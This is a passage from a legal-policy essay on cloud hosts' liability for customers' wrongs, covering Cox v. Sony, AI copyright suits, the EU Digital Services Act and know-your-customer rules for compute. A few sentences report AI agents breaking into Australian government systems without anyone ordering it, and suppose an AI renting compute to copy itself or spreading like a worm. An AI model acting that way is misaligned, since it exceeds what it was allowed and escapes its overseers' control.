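Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers on similar grounds. The makers knew that some dealers supplied the drug cartels, but Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales or shown that the makers were trying to help such sales succeed.

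Under *Taamneh*, a judge must weigh how much help the defendant gave, how directly, and with what knowledge, while under the Betamax rule the judge looks mostly at the product. In *Cox*, the justices disagreed about which approach copyright law should follow.

### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegally shared songs to internet connections, and the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Each notice identified a connection, which might serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, so Cox could not tell which person had used it.

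Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended service if more came in, and considered termination after the thirteenth. During those two years it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. The record companies had evidence that the manager in charge of piracy compliance had told his team to "F the DMCA" (the Digital Millennium Copyright Act), according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. In an earlier case, an appeals court had ruled that Cox could not use the Act's safe harbour for this period because it had not reasonably implemented a policy on repeat infringers.

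A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, just under $100,000 each. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement it has the right and ability to supervise. The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious finding because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox earned the same whether or not they pirated music. It upheld the contributory finding, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough, but ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court agreed to review only the contributory claim.

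All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or supplied a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox did neither, since it had warned people against piracy and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and responding weakly was no longer enough for liability, which ended the *Gershwin* rule.

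The record companies replied that this would make the safe harbour pointless. Congress would have had little reason to promise protection to providers that terminate repeat infringers if providers that keep them faced no liability anyway. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences and does not impose liability. The Act also provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider that argues it did not infringe. This reading of the text is correct, but it does not explain why Congress thought access providers needed the defence.

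Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, call the decision a welcome corrective. Ochoa is less impressed with its reasoning, because the majority took its list of two routes to liability from patent law and from a *Grokster* concurrence by three justices, which never suggested the list was complete. He grants that the new rule is clear and should be fairly easy for lower courts to apply.

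### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was wrong. She argued that *Grokster* had expressly preserved other forms of fault-based liability from the common law. She also argued that Congress relied on the threat of liability when it offered providers a safe harbour in section 512, and that a provider facing no such threat has no reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect under the rule the majority later adopted.

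Her examples are hard to dismiss. Under the majority's rule, an internet provider can knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website contains only pirated material, or to a man who tells it that a more scrupulous competitor cut him off after years of piracy. In either case it owes the copyright owners nothing, because it didn't encourage the piracy and internet access has other uses.

She would have applied ordinary aiding and abetting, which also requires intent but lets a court infer it from what the supplier knew. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox would not have been liable under this test because its knowledge was too vague. It knew that a connection would probably be used for more piracy, but not who was responsible, and some connections belonged to smaller internet companies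 with thousands of customers.

A cloud host could easily fail her test, even though Cox passed it. If an account runs a single app and the host has good evidence of what the app does, the host knows whom it is helping and with what. Ochoa points out that Sony, in the Betamax case, sold its recorders and had nothing more to do with the buyers, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn about a particular customer's conduct while it can still stop helping. The majority did not discuss this difference. That is the most serious gap in its reasoning for cloud hosting, where the provider supplies the machine anew every hour.

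Her prediction about the safe harbour has some early support. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google, facing a suit by textbook publishers over advertisements for counterfeit books, dropped its safe-harbour defence after *Cox*. The publishers then lost their bid to see the notices Google had received from others. Dropping the defence is a litigation tactic and doesn't prove that Google has stopped acting on notices. Ochoa expects companies that store customers' files to keep removing them, because they may otherwise face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which depends on intent. The prediction is better founded for access providers, which store nothing.

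### The first rulings on technology suppliers

Within two weeks of *Cox*, the Supreme Court set aside a similar judgment against Grande, another internet provider, and told the appeals court to reconsider. Suits against AI companies changed almost as quickly. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), a post on the AI copyright litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, predicts that most of the remaining contributory claims will be dropped or dismissed.

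The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes two early rulings that went the other way. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over a software toolkit for building language models, alleging that it included scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) answered that the download was optional, that users had to modify a script to turn it on, and that the company had never promoted the toolkit for infringement. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim continue because the authors had challenged the scripts, not the whole toolkit, and the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that he dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to plead it again.

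Much therefore depends on what counts as "the service". NVIDIA's toolkit, like a video recorder, has many uses, but a single script inside it may have only one. A large cloud provider sells hundreds of separate tools, and claimants will now look for the narrowest one that fits their case.

In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer's company alleged that it had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter had ignored them. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California allowed the copyright claims to proceed. It distinguished *Cox* in a footnote on the ground that the company in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is difficult to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion, which rules out liability based only on knowledge and insufficient action, since doing nothing is surely the clearest case of insufficient action. The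 court's ruling on the other copyright theories may be easier to defend, because X itself stored and displayed the photographs. Both rulings took the claimants' allegations as true, so neither establishes what NVIDIA or Twitter did.

Thomas stated the *Cox* rule for "the provider of a service" without qualification. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits harder to win against technology companies generally, including AI companies whose users infringe. Copyright owners prefer a narrower reading. The Copyright Alliance, which backed Sony, thinks the ruling covers only internet providers that do not copy, distribute or host infringing material, according to Ritti and Whitford's *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (2026). On that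 reading, it would not help a cloud host. Zvi Rosen, a law professor who drafted a brief for Sony's side, told Ritti and Whitford that contributory claims are weaker but still viable.

### Microsoft as OpenAI's supplier

The closest thing to a test case for cloud hosting is the New York litigation over OpenAI's training data. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. Newspapers and authors sued both companies, and in April 2025 the court allowed the newspapers' contributory claims to proceed (Loeb & Loeb, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, 2025).

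After *Cox*, the New York Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and concentrated on Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The newspaper asked permission to add a new version of the claim, which *NYT Escalates OpenAI Lawsuit, Accuses Microsoft of Building Supercomputer to Steal Articles* summarises as an accusation that Microsoft built a supercomputer expressly to help OpenAI take copyrighted material.

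In August 2026, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add a new contributory infringement claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. They could have pleaded inducement or tailoring before *Cox*, and doing so now would have meant reopening the collection of evidence about Microsoft's intent. He therefore did not decide whether a supercomputer built for one AI developer can be "tailored to infringement". The newspapers withdrew their contributory claims against Microsoft.

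The authors did not, and Microsoft (2026) asked the court in September to dismiss theirs. The authors emphasise that the system was "bespoke" and that Microsoft knew, or had reason to know, what OpenAI was copying. Microsoft answers that it tailored the machine to training language models, not to infringement. It cites the authors' own complaint, which asserts that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or public-domain books. The same machine would have worked for training on those books.

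This is a strong argument under the majority's wording. A computer that runs identically on licensed and pirated books has an obvious lawful use, even if an engineer tailored it closely to one customer. The authors also allege that Microsoft kept helping after it learned that the dataset included copyrighted works. That knowledge might have mattered under *Gershwin*, and perhaps under Sotomayor's test, but the majority requires encouragement.

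The authors have since put more weight on other grounds. PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a heavily redacted brief of 24 October, in a case over 194 works. The authors still argue contributory infringement, but they also contend that Microsoft infringed directly by passing copies of their books to OpenAI in return for something of value, and that it is vicariously liable for OpenAI's copying. Neither claim requires proof of intent. A host that only rents out machines would not face such a direct claim, because it hands over no books.

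### An intent test in the three cases

*Cox* is a copyright decision, but its test could serve as a general rule for hosts. Under that rule, the woman whose photograph went through the nudify app would have no claim against a company that merely rented servers to the operator. Neither her warning nor proof that the customer's business consisted entirely of such images would change this, because "tailored" describes what the host sells, and a rented server can run anything. She would need evidence that the host had encouraged such businesses, such as by advertising to operators whom other hosts had expelled.

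A managed model service is in a weaker position if it offers a model that someone has adapted specifically to undress people in photographs. Under the reasoning in *Nazemian*, a court could treat that one model as the service and find that it has no substantial lawful use, though it would easily find such a use for a general image model.

An intent test requires almost nothing of the host in the case of the training run. Deliberate ignorance of who owns the customer might count as knowledge, as it does in patent law. But Ochoa explains that patent law requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A host that simply never asked about ownership has not done that. Even if the host knew for certain who the owner was, that would not show that it wanted the model used for cyberattacks.

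The Medicare intrusion is the easiest case for the host. OpenAI says nobody there ordered the break-in, so a firm that rented out the machine could hardly have intended it. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann imagines defendants citing *Cox* in disputes over AI systems that go wrong though nobody designed them to. Sparing the host liability also seems fair here, because the Australian agency knows which developer ran the agent, and that developer has plenty of money.

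The fairness argument is much harder to make in the image case, because making the user pay is attractive only when someone can find the user, and the operators of these apps take care that nobody can. Even in *Cox*, the Court acknowledged that suing infringers one by one does little to stem online piracy, but it regarded that as a problem for Congress.

### What *Cox* does not reach

The decision covers one kind of claim under one statute, and it formally leaves vicarious and direct copyright liability unchanged. Trademark law still has its own test, from *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), under which a supplier is liable if it continues to serve someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld both trademark and copyright liability against a company that rented servers to sellers of counterfeit goods and ignored repeated notices.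 *Cox* has weakened the copyright basis for that judgment, and Ochoa predicts that defendants will now challenge the trademark rule as well.

State courts also define their own torts. Many hold people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to a wrong, and negligence does not require intent. A claim under a state law against nudification would therefore depend on that state's rules on liability for assisting a wrong, and on Section 230.

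Criminal law usually requires a helper to intend the crime, but Congress has made exceptions. Anyone who knowingly provides services to an organisation on the government's list of foreign terrorist groups commits a federal offence, even if they do not want to further its violence. Under export controls and economic sanctions, the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent. *Cox* does not settle whether renting out a remote machine counts as an export.

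The European Union has chosen a different rule, under which a host loses its exemption if it has specific knowledge and fails to act. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows of a specific illegal upload and does not promptly remove it. A cloud company with customers in both the United States and the European Union therefore cannot rely on the American rule alone. Congress could also change that rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it might define material contribution in the statute or make some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory.

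### Decisions close to the user

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation that filed a brief on Cox's side, has long argued on civil-liberties grounds that companies running the internet's infrastructure should not judge content. A social network can delete one post and hear an appeal from its author, but an access provider or server host usually has to cut off a whole household or business, including people who have no contract with it and may never learn who made the decision. If infrastructure companies did judge content, governments and pressure groups would soon notice that a few of them could silence almost anyone. This argument has some force for AI because so many applications run on a handful of clouds.

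Two lawsuits against the content delivery network Cloudflare show how courts dealt with such suppliers before *Cox*. In *ALS Scan v. Cloudflare*, a producer of adult images complained that Cloudflare kept temporary copies of pages from pirate sites. In 2018 a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the contributory claim before trial, and the parties settled. In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), makers of wedding dresses sued because shops selling imitations had copied their photographs. Another California judge ruled for Cloudflare because the photographs would have stayed online without its help, and loading a page slightly faster did not contribute materially to the infringement.

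*Mon Cheri* somewhat weakens the case for an intent requirement, because Cloudflare won under the old rule, which already separated distant suppliers from close ones by how much they had helped. Courts could have kept protecting the electric company the same way. A host is closer, because the website or model stops when its server does, at least until the customer finds another. But a close supplier is not always liable. ALS Scan sued Steadfast, a company that leased servers to an image-sharing site, and lost in 2020. Steadfast had passed each notice to its customer, and the images had come down.

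The civil-liberties argument is weakest when a customer builds a service only to do harm. Cutting off a household over one teenager's downloads punishes everyone who lives there, but no innocent user loses anything when a provider cuts off a site that only digitally undresses women without their consent. The operator of such a site is also very unlikely to moderate it. Sotomayor's example of a wholly pirate website illustrates the same point.

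Defenders of the intent rule can reply that a judge should decide which customers are like that. American courts can already bring in a supplier that has done no wrong itself, since an injunction can bind those who knowingly act in concert with the defendant. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York court applied such an order to Cloudflare, which was serving imitations of Grooveshark, a defunct music site. The woman in the image case would have to sue an operator she cannot name and persuade a judge to act, and the app would keep running in the meantime.

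## The case for a duty to act on notice

A duty to act on notice is a middle position between an intent test and a duty to inspect customers. A host must respond once someone tells it about a specific wrong, but it need not look for wrongdoing itself. This protects customers' privacy until there is a reason to intrude on it. It also answers Justice Sotomayor's objection that a supplier may keep helping a customer it knows is harming people. Supporters usually insist that only a precise and well-supported complaint should count, to avoid the hasty deletions that the court in *Zeran* feared.

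### The European procedure

Articles 16 to 18 of the Digital Services Act turn this view into a procedure. In the Council of the European Union's text, they apply to hosting services of every size, so they bind a company that rents out servers as well as a social network.

Under article 16, a host must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. In a complete notice, the sender explains why they think the material is illegal, gives its exact electronic location and their own name and email address, and states that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. Someone reporting child sexual abuse may stay anonymous. The notice can concern any kind of illegality and, unlike a copyright notice under section 512, needs no statement under penalty of perjury. The sender may describe the location in a way that suits the type of hosting, so an internet address and a time might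 be enough for a rented server.

A notice gives the host knowledge, and so puts its exemption at risk, if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice that reproduces a threat to kill a named person would pass that test. A complaint that a customer's software contains a rival's trade secrets probably would not, since the host would have to study both products. The host must still process the weaker complaint, decide on it without undue delay, and tell the sender the result and how to challenge it. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days, although under its recitals the host should act immediately when someone's life or safety is at risk. Article 16 itself does not require the host to delete anything, and a host that rejects a clear notice only risks losing its exemption.

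If the host acts, article 17 entitles the customer to a statement of reasons, whether the host removes one file or closes the whole account. The statement sets out the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. It identifies the complainant only where strictly necessary.

Cloud customers get less protection than users of social networks, though they often have more to lose. Only online platforms must run an internal appeals system, take part in out-of-court settlement, and stop processing complaints from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones. A business whose host shuts down its servers by mistake gets a statement of reasons and can go to court.

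Article 18 requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of anything suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, an offence that threatens a person's life or safety. Examples in the recitals include human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism. The duty applies even without a notice, but the host need not search for such information, and the Act provides no legal basis for profiling customers to find offenders.

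### Removing one item from a rented server

Takedown works best when the unlawful item stays in one place, as a web page does, because the company that stores it can delete it. An image model on a rented server may send a picture to the user and keep no copy, so there may be nothing to delete when someone complains, and the model can make another in seconds. Deleting the model would stop that, but the host would have to access the customer's disk and work out which file to remove, and it might destroy something with many lawful uses. In practice, the host usually has to stop everything the customer runs on the machine.

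The Act's recitals address part of this difficulty. They provide that a host's action should be strictly targeted, and that a host that cannot remove the specific item for technical or operational reasons should tell the complainant. They do not settle whether that host must then shut down the whole server. Article 6 makes no exception for technical difficulty, so a host that only explains the problem is taking a risk.

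A company that runs the models itself can be more precise about what it removes. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* describes a Chinese platform whose users could upload pictures of Ultraman, a copyrighted character, train a model on them and generate new images. Hogan Lovells explains that the company claimed a safe harbour, arguing that it had only integrated other people's open-source models and that its users supplied the training pictures. The company lost, and Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI-generated content and copyright infringement in China* reports that the court ordered it to remove the infringing images and models and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200). The court refused to make it delete everything connected with Ultraman, because some uses were lawful.

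### *Locojoy v. Alibaba Cloud*

The best-known case on rented servers also comes from China, and *云服务商的侵权责任认定探析*, an analysis by the law firm Guantao, recounts it. Locojoy, a Beijing company, made the mobile game *My Name Is MT Online*. In August 2015, players told the company that a website, callmt.com, was offering another version and taking payments for it. Locojoy found that the site had copied its game data, but could not identify the operator from public registration records.

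The copied game ran on a server rented from Alibaba Cloud. In October Locojoy sent the host three notices, using a support page, email and a courier, asking it to delete the game and identify the customer. Alibaba Cloud forwarded the notices to the customer but deleted nothing, according to Conventus Law (2020).

In 2017 the Shijingshan District Court in Beijing ruled for Locojoy. It held that a cloud host need not check in advance what customers store, but once the host learns of a loss, it must take reasonable steps to stop that loss from growing. The court awarded 250,000 yuan in damages and 11,240 yuan in expenses.

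The Beijing Intellectual Property Court reversed that judgment in 2019. China's copyright regulations set notice-and-takedown rules for specific kinds of online service, and the court decided that server rental was not one of them. It therefore applied article 36 of the Tort Liability Law, under which a provider that receives a notice must take "necessary measures", such as deletion or blocking, or share liability for any further damage.

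The defects in Locojoy's notices were enough for it to lose the case. The first notice went to a channel for customers' technical problems, although Alibaba Cloud's website had a separate one for complaints. The other two lacked the details a host would need to find the material and judge it. But the court also considered what a host could reasonably do. Alibaba Cloud could shut down the server or empty it, but it could not directly control a particular file. The court stressed the confidentiality of customers' data and thought that harsher demands would damage the industry and its customers' confidence. Forwarding the complaint was therefore a reasonable measure. Guantao explains that it warns the customer and may limit the damage.

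Confidentiality is a good reason for a host not to search a customer's files, but it doesn't explain why the host should do nothing after forwarding a complaint. Forwarding a complaint to someone selling a pirated game tells them little they don't already know. Guantao worries that a shutdown would disrupt unrelated customers, but a host can normally stop one customer's machine and leave the others running. Locojoy gained more from a criminal case against the game's operators, who agreed during the prosecution to pay the company 4 million yuan. They had taken more than 2.7 million yuan from this and other games.

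Another Chinese court went further in the host's favour, according to Bird & Bird's *ISP liability in China*. It ruled that WeChat had no takedown duty for the "mini-programs" that run inside its app, because WeChat neither stored their content nor had access to the developers' servers. Conventus Law, however, warns that *Locojoy* does not establish a general rule and that forwarding may not always be enough. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires a provider to forward a valid notice and to take necessary measures suited to the evidence and the type of service.

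### A ladder of responses

Forwarding makes more sense as the first of several steps than as the whole of a host's duty.

| Step | What a host of rented servers does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Sends the complaint to the customer and keeps its own records of the machine | Any reasonably precise complaint |
| Demand an answer | Sets a deadline for the customer to fix the problem or dispute the complaint | The customer may have a good answer, or can act more precisely than the host |
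| Restrict | Cuts the machine off from the public internet, or refuses to rent the customer more machines, but leaves its files alone | The customer gives no adequate answer, or serious harm is continuing |
| Suspend | Stops everything the customer runs | The business is plainly unlawful, or lesser steps have failed |

Chinese law has a model for the second step. FICPI, a federation of intellectual property attorneys, explains that a seller on a shopping platform can answer a forwarded complaint with a statement that it did not infringe and preliminary evidence to support it. The platform passes this to the complainant, who has 15 days to show that it has gone to the authorities or to court. A cloud host could use a similar exchange before cutting off a customer. Defenders of the intent test object that a host cannot know whether a copy is licensed or a person consented, but the customer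 ought to know and can produce a licence if it has one.

The ladder gives hosts less certainty than a fixed deadline would. A host can easily check whether it deleted a file within two days, but it is harder to tell whether it moved from one step to the next as fast as a court will later think right. If the penalty for moving too slowly is large, hosts will tend to start with suspension. A rule could reduce that temptation by protecting hosts that follow published steps, and by letting them skip some only when the harm is grave and the evidence is clear.

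### A complaint about the image app

Suppose the woman in the image-app case lives in the European Union and the app runs on a server there. She may have trouble finding the host, because a content delivery network usually hides the address of the server behind it. She would then have to ask the network to name the host or pass on her complaint.

In her notice, she can give the app's address, attach the original and altered photographs, and say that she never agreed. Even if she cannot point to a stored copy of the picture, she can argue that the app itself is illegal content, because the Act defines that term to include information that is unlawful in relation to an activity, such as providing a service.

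That argument is easier to make with test results. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, argues that nudify sites break the law. It tested several with AI-generated pictures of fictional adults and children, and most let it upload the pictures of children. A host that received such evidence about a customer could hardly claim that the illegality was unclear, and might have to inform the police under article 18.

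Forwarding her complaint to the operator would probably achieve little, and the host should leave out her name. Demanding an answer is more useful because it lets the host tell careless customers from predatory ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included general image editors and clothes-changing tools in its survey, and people in the fashion industry often use the latter. The maker of such a tool can add a filter and tell the host it has done so. An operator that advertises undressing has no comparable answer, so the host could reasonably cut its server off from the public within a day or two, without waiting for more complaints.

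The host also knows which of the reported sites belong to one account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had to infer this from shared icons, contact addresses and servers. It found at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator among the 28 it examined closely. Ten other domains shared an IP address at Vercel, which is weak evidence of a common operator because unrelated customers of a large host may share one.

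### What publicity has changed

Journalists and researchers have told the suppliers, in a loose sense, what some of their customers do. In its 2025 survey, Indicator reviewed 85 undressing sites by hand. It found that 62 appeared to use Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through companies such as Coinbase and PayPal, either directly or through an intermediary.

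Such a count gives a European host only general knowledge, so it would not end the host's exemption from liability. A list of addresses sent to the host, with evidence for each, would come much closer to ending it.

Publicity alone seems to have had little effect on the trade in 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October, 4% more than six months earlier. Five of the ten used Cloudflare and six offered Google sign-in.

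App stores have since been more responsive. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026. It no longer found them when it repeated the searches in June, and concluded that both companies had acted. A store can remove one app without affecting anything else, which a host of rented servers often cannot do. The institute also warns that sites can move quickly to another supplier, so the effect of one company's action may not last.

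### The Take It Down Act

The United States has no general notice duty for hosts, but it now has one for intimate images. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Act makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish such images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown. It also gave "covered platforms" a year to set up a removal procedure. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that procedure and intends to do so "vigorously", Siegel, Xenakis and colleagues report in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026).

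A removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, according to the National Law Review. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a platform which follows the procedure is protected from claims over the removal even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act provides no counter-notice process for the person who posted the image. A platform in doubt therefore has a strong incentive to delete the image, so evidence about wrongful removals is important.

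Cloud hosts are probably outside the Act. Its main definition of a covered platform is a website, online service or app that "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (Nelson Mullins, 2025). A company that rents out servers may serve the public, but it does not primarily provide a forum. The definition also covers services that publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. A claimant might try to apply that wording to a host that specialises in undressing sites, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a general cloud company, because such customers are a tiny part of its business.

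The Act also applies only to images published on the platform. If the app shows the picture only to the user who ordered it, the woman has no published image to report. Once he posts it on a social network, the network must remove it within 48 hours of her request, but the app keeps running. Extending the deadline to cloud hosts would help her, but it would leave them little time to do anything except cut off the customer.

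### Harm that is over before the notice

A notice rule depends on someone noticing the problem in time. In the Medicare case, the agency heard about the intrusion almost three months after it happened, long after a host could have prevented anything. During a training run, there is also not yet any wrong to report.

Supporters can reply that a late complaint may still prevent the next intrusion, and OpenAI's agents entered other Australian systems besides Medicare's portal. If any of the affected agencies had spotted an intrusion at once, its records would probably have contained an internet address and a time. Usually only the host can connect those to a particular customer. If OpenAI had rented the machines, a forwarded complaint could have alerted it in June, weeks before its security team documented the break-in. Forwarding works much better with a customer that does not know what its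 software is doing than with one that sells pirated games.

An agent that is still running may reach another system within minutes, so the host may have to cut off its network access before asking for an explanation. Even then, the rule does nothing about a single fast intrusion that the victim fails to detect.

The training run lasts for months, so the host has more time to act, and the warning need not come from a victim. A security agency might discover that a government under sanctions controls the customer and tell the host early enough for stopping the run to matter. Article 16 fits such a warning poorly, because it concerns specific items of illegal content, and a half-trained model is not illegal content just because of who owns it. An order under sanctions law would be more suitable. Whether the host receives a notice or an order, someone outside the company first has to find out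 who controls the customer.

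## The case for identifying and reporting customers

Know-your-customer rules would require cloud hosts to find out who controls a customer before supplying the machines. Supporters want hosts to identify anyone who uses large amounts of compute, keep records of that use and report some customers to the government. A host that skipped the required checks could be fined even if the customer's model did no harm. Supporters do not want hosts to be liable for what customers do, so a host that had made the checks would owe nothing if a customer's model later helped someone attack a power grid.

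The argument for requiring hosts to identify and report customers is that hosts and governments know different things. A host can learn a customer's name and owners, and it already tracks how many chips the customer uses, but it can hardly predict what a half-trained model will be able to do. A security agency may recognise that a holding company belongs to a foreign army, but it does not know that the company has just ordered 30,000 chips. Banks have long worked under similar rules, and their record is evidence of whether such checks find the right people. The checks also intrude on customers who have done nothing wrong, which raises privacy and constitutional questions.

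### A threshold for the largest users

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) begins with a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were.

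They advised against a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought American providers would lose business while Chinese firms built their own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in keeping the customers. A rented chip stays in the host's building, and the host can stop the service at any time. A seller cannot recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster.

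Under their scheme, the government would first set a threshold, measured in total computational operations. Hosts bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Software rarely keeps a chip fully busy. If a chip runs at 40% of that rate, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the company in the training-run case rents 30,000 of these chips for 100 days, it uses 72 million chip-hours and performs roughly 10^26 operations. A student who rents one chip for a week performs about 400,000 times fewer, so a threshold anywhere near the company's total would not affect the student.

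Above the threshold, the host would collect information about the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile specified by the government. The government could also require the host to refuse certain customers. Egan and Heim would have the Commerce Department run the scheme, work out the details with the industry and revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

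A customer could try to evade the threshold by splitting a training run among several hosts. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate in detecting evasion, and the government to explain what information providers may share without breaking antitrust law. They also want other countries to adopt compatible rules, since a customer turned away in one country could otherwise go to another.

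The proposal covers the computing power used to train models, but not what companies use to run them afterwards. It would do nothing about the image app, whose operator could serve many users with a few chips. It is relevant to the agent case, though, because Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for instance to run more copies. A host that insisted on a real legal entity behind every large account would make that harder.

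### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

In 2024 Heim, Egan and six others expanded the idea into an account of what hosts could do for regulators. They describe four roles for hosts and treat reporting to the authorities as a related but separate duty.

As a securer, the host protects the customer's model and data from thieves and attackers. This matters for public safety because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. As a record keeper, the host records who used how much compute and when, which would help investigators trace an intrusion like the one in the Medicare case.

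A host acting as a verifier checks what its customers report. Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above 10^26 operations. A developer might not declare one, since it gains little by inviting an inspection. The host could confirm the customer's identity, determine whether the machines were mainly training a model or running one, and compare the compute used with the developer's declaration. Heim and colleagues consider this one of the main attractions of their plan, because regulators otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose.

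As an enforcer, the host limits or denies a customer's access to compute if the customer has broken the rules. It might turn away a developer without a required licence, or shut down a system that is spreading like a computer worm.

The host's role as enforcer is the hardest to reconcile with the modest justification for know-your-customer rules. Keeping billing records costs a host little and harms no customer by itself, but cutting off a training run can ruin a company. If the state wants a run stopped, a regulator should make that decision and the customer should be able to challenge it, because a host that fears a fine will refuse doubtful customers just as one that fears damages does.

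Heim and colleagues would also cover domestic customers, because a company in California can train a dangerous model as easily as one in Shanghai. American governments have rarely covered domestic customers.

### Executive orders and bills, 2021 to 2026

The first federal step toward identifying cloud customers was a response to hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and abandoning them before investigators could trace anyone. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of rented servers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them.

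President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to propose that hosts report any foreign customer using their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until officials worked out a better definition, this meant a model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The order also required anyone who owned such a cluster, including American companies, to report its location and computing power.

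In January 2024 the Commerce Department combined the two orders in one proposal. Every American provider of rented servers would have had to run a customer identification programme, collecting each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make similar checks.

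These identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. In the image-app case, an American host would have had a record of who owned the foreign company behind the app, and the woman could have asked a court to order its disclosure. None of the later measures would give her that option. A host would still have had to ask all its customers whether they were foreign, so exempting Americans would have saved it less work than it might seem.

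The reporting duty was narrower. A host would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce planned to publish the technical criteria separately so that it could revise them. The words "could result" would have led to over-reporting, because customers can use a large block of rented chips for many things and a cautious host would have reported every such rental.

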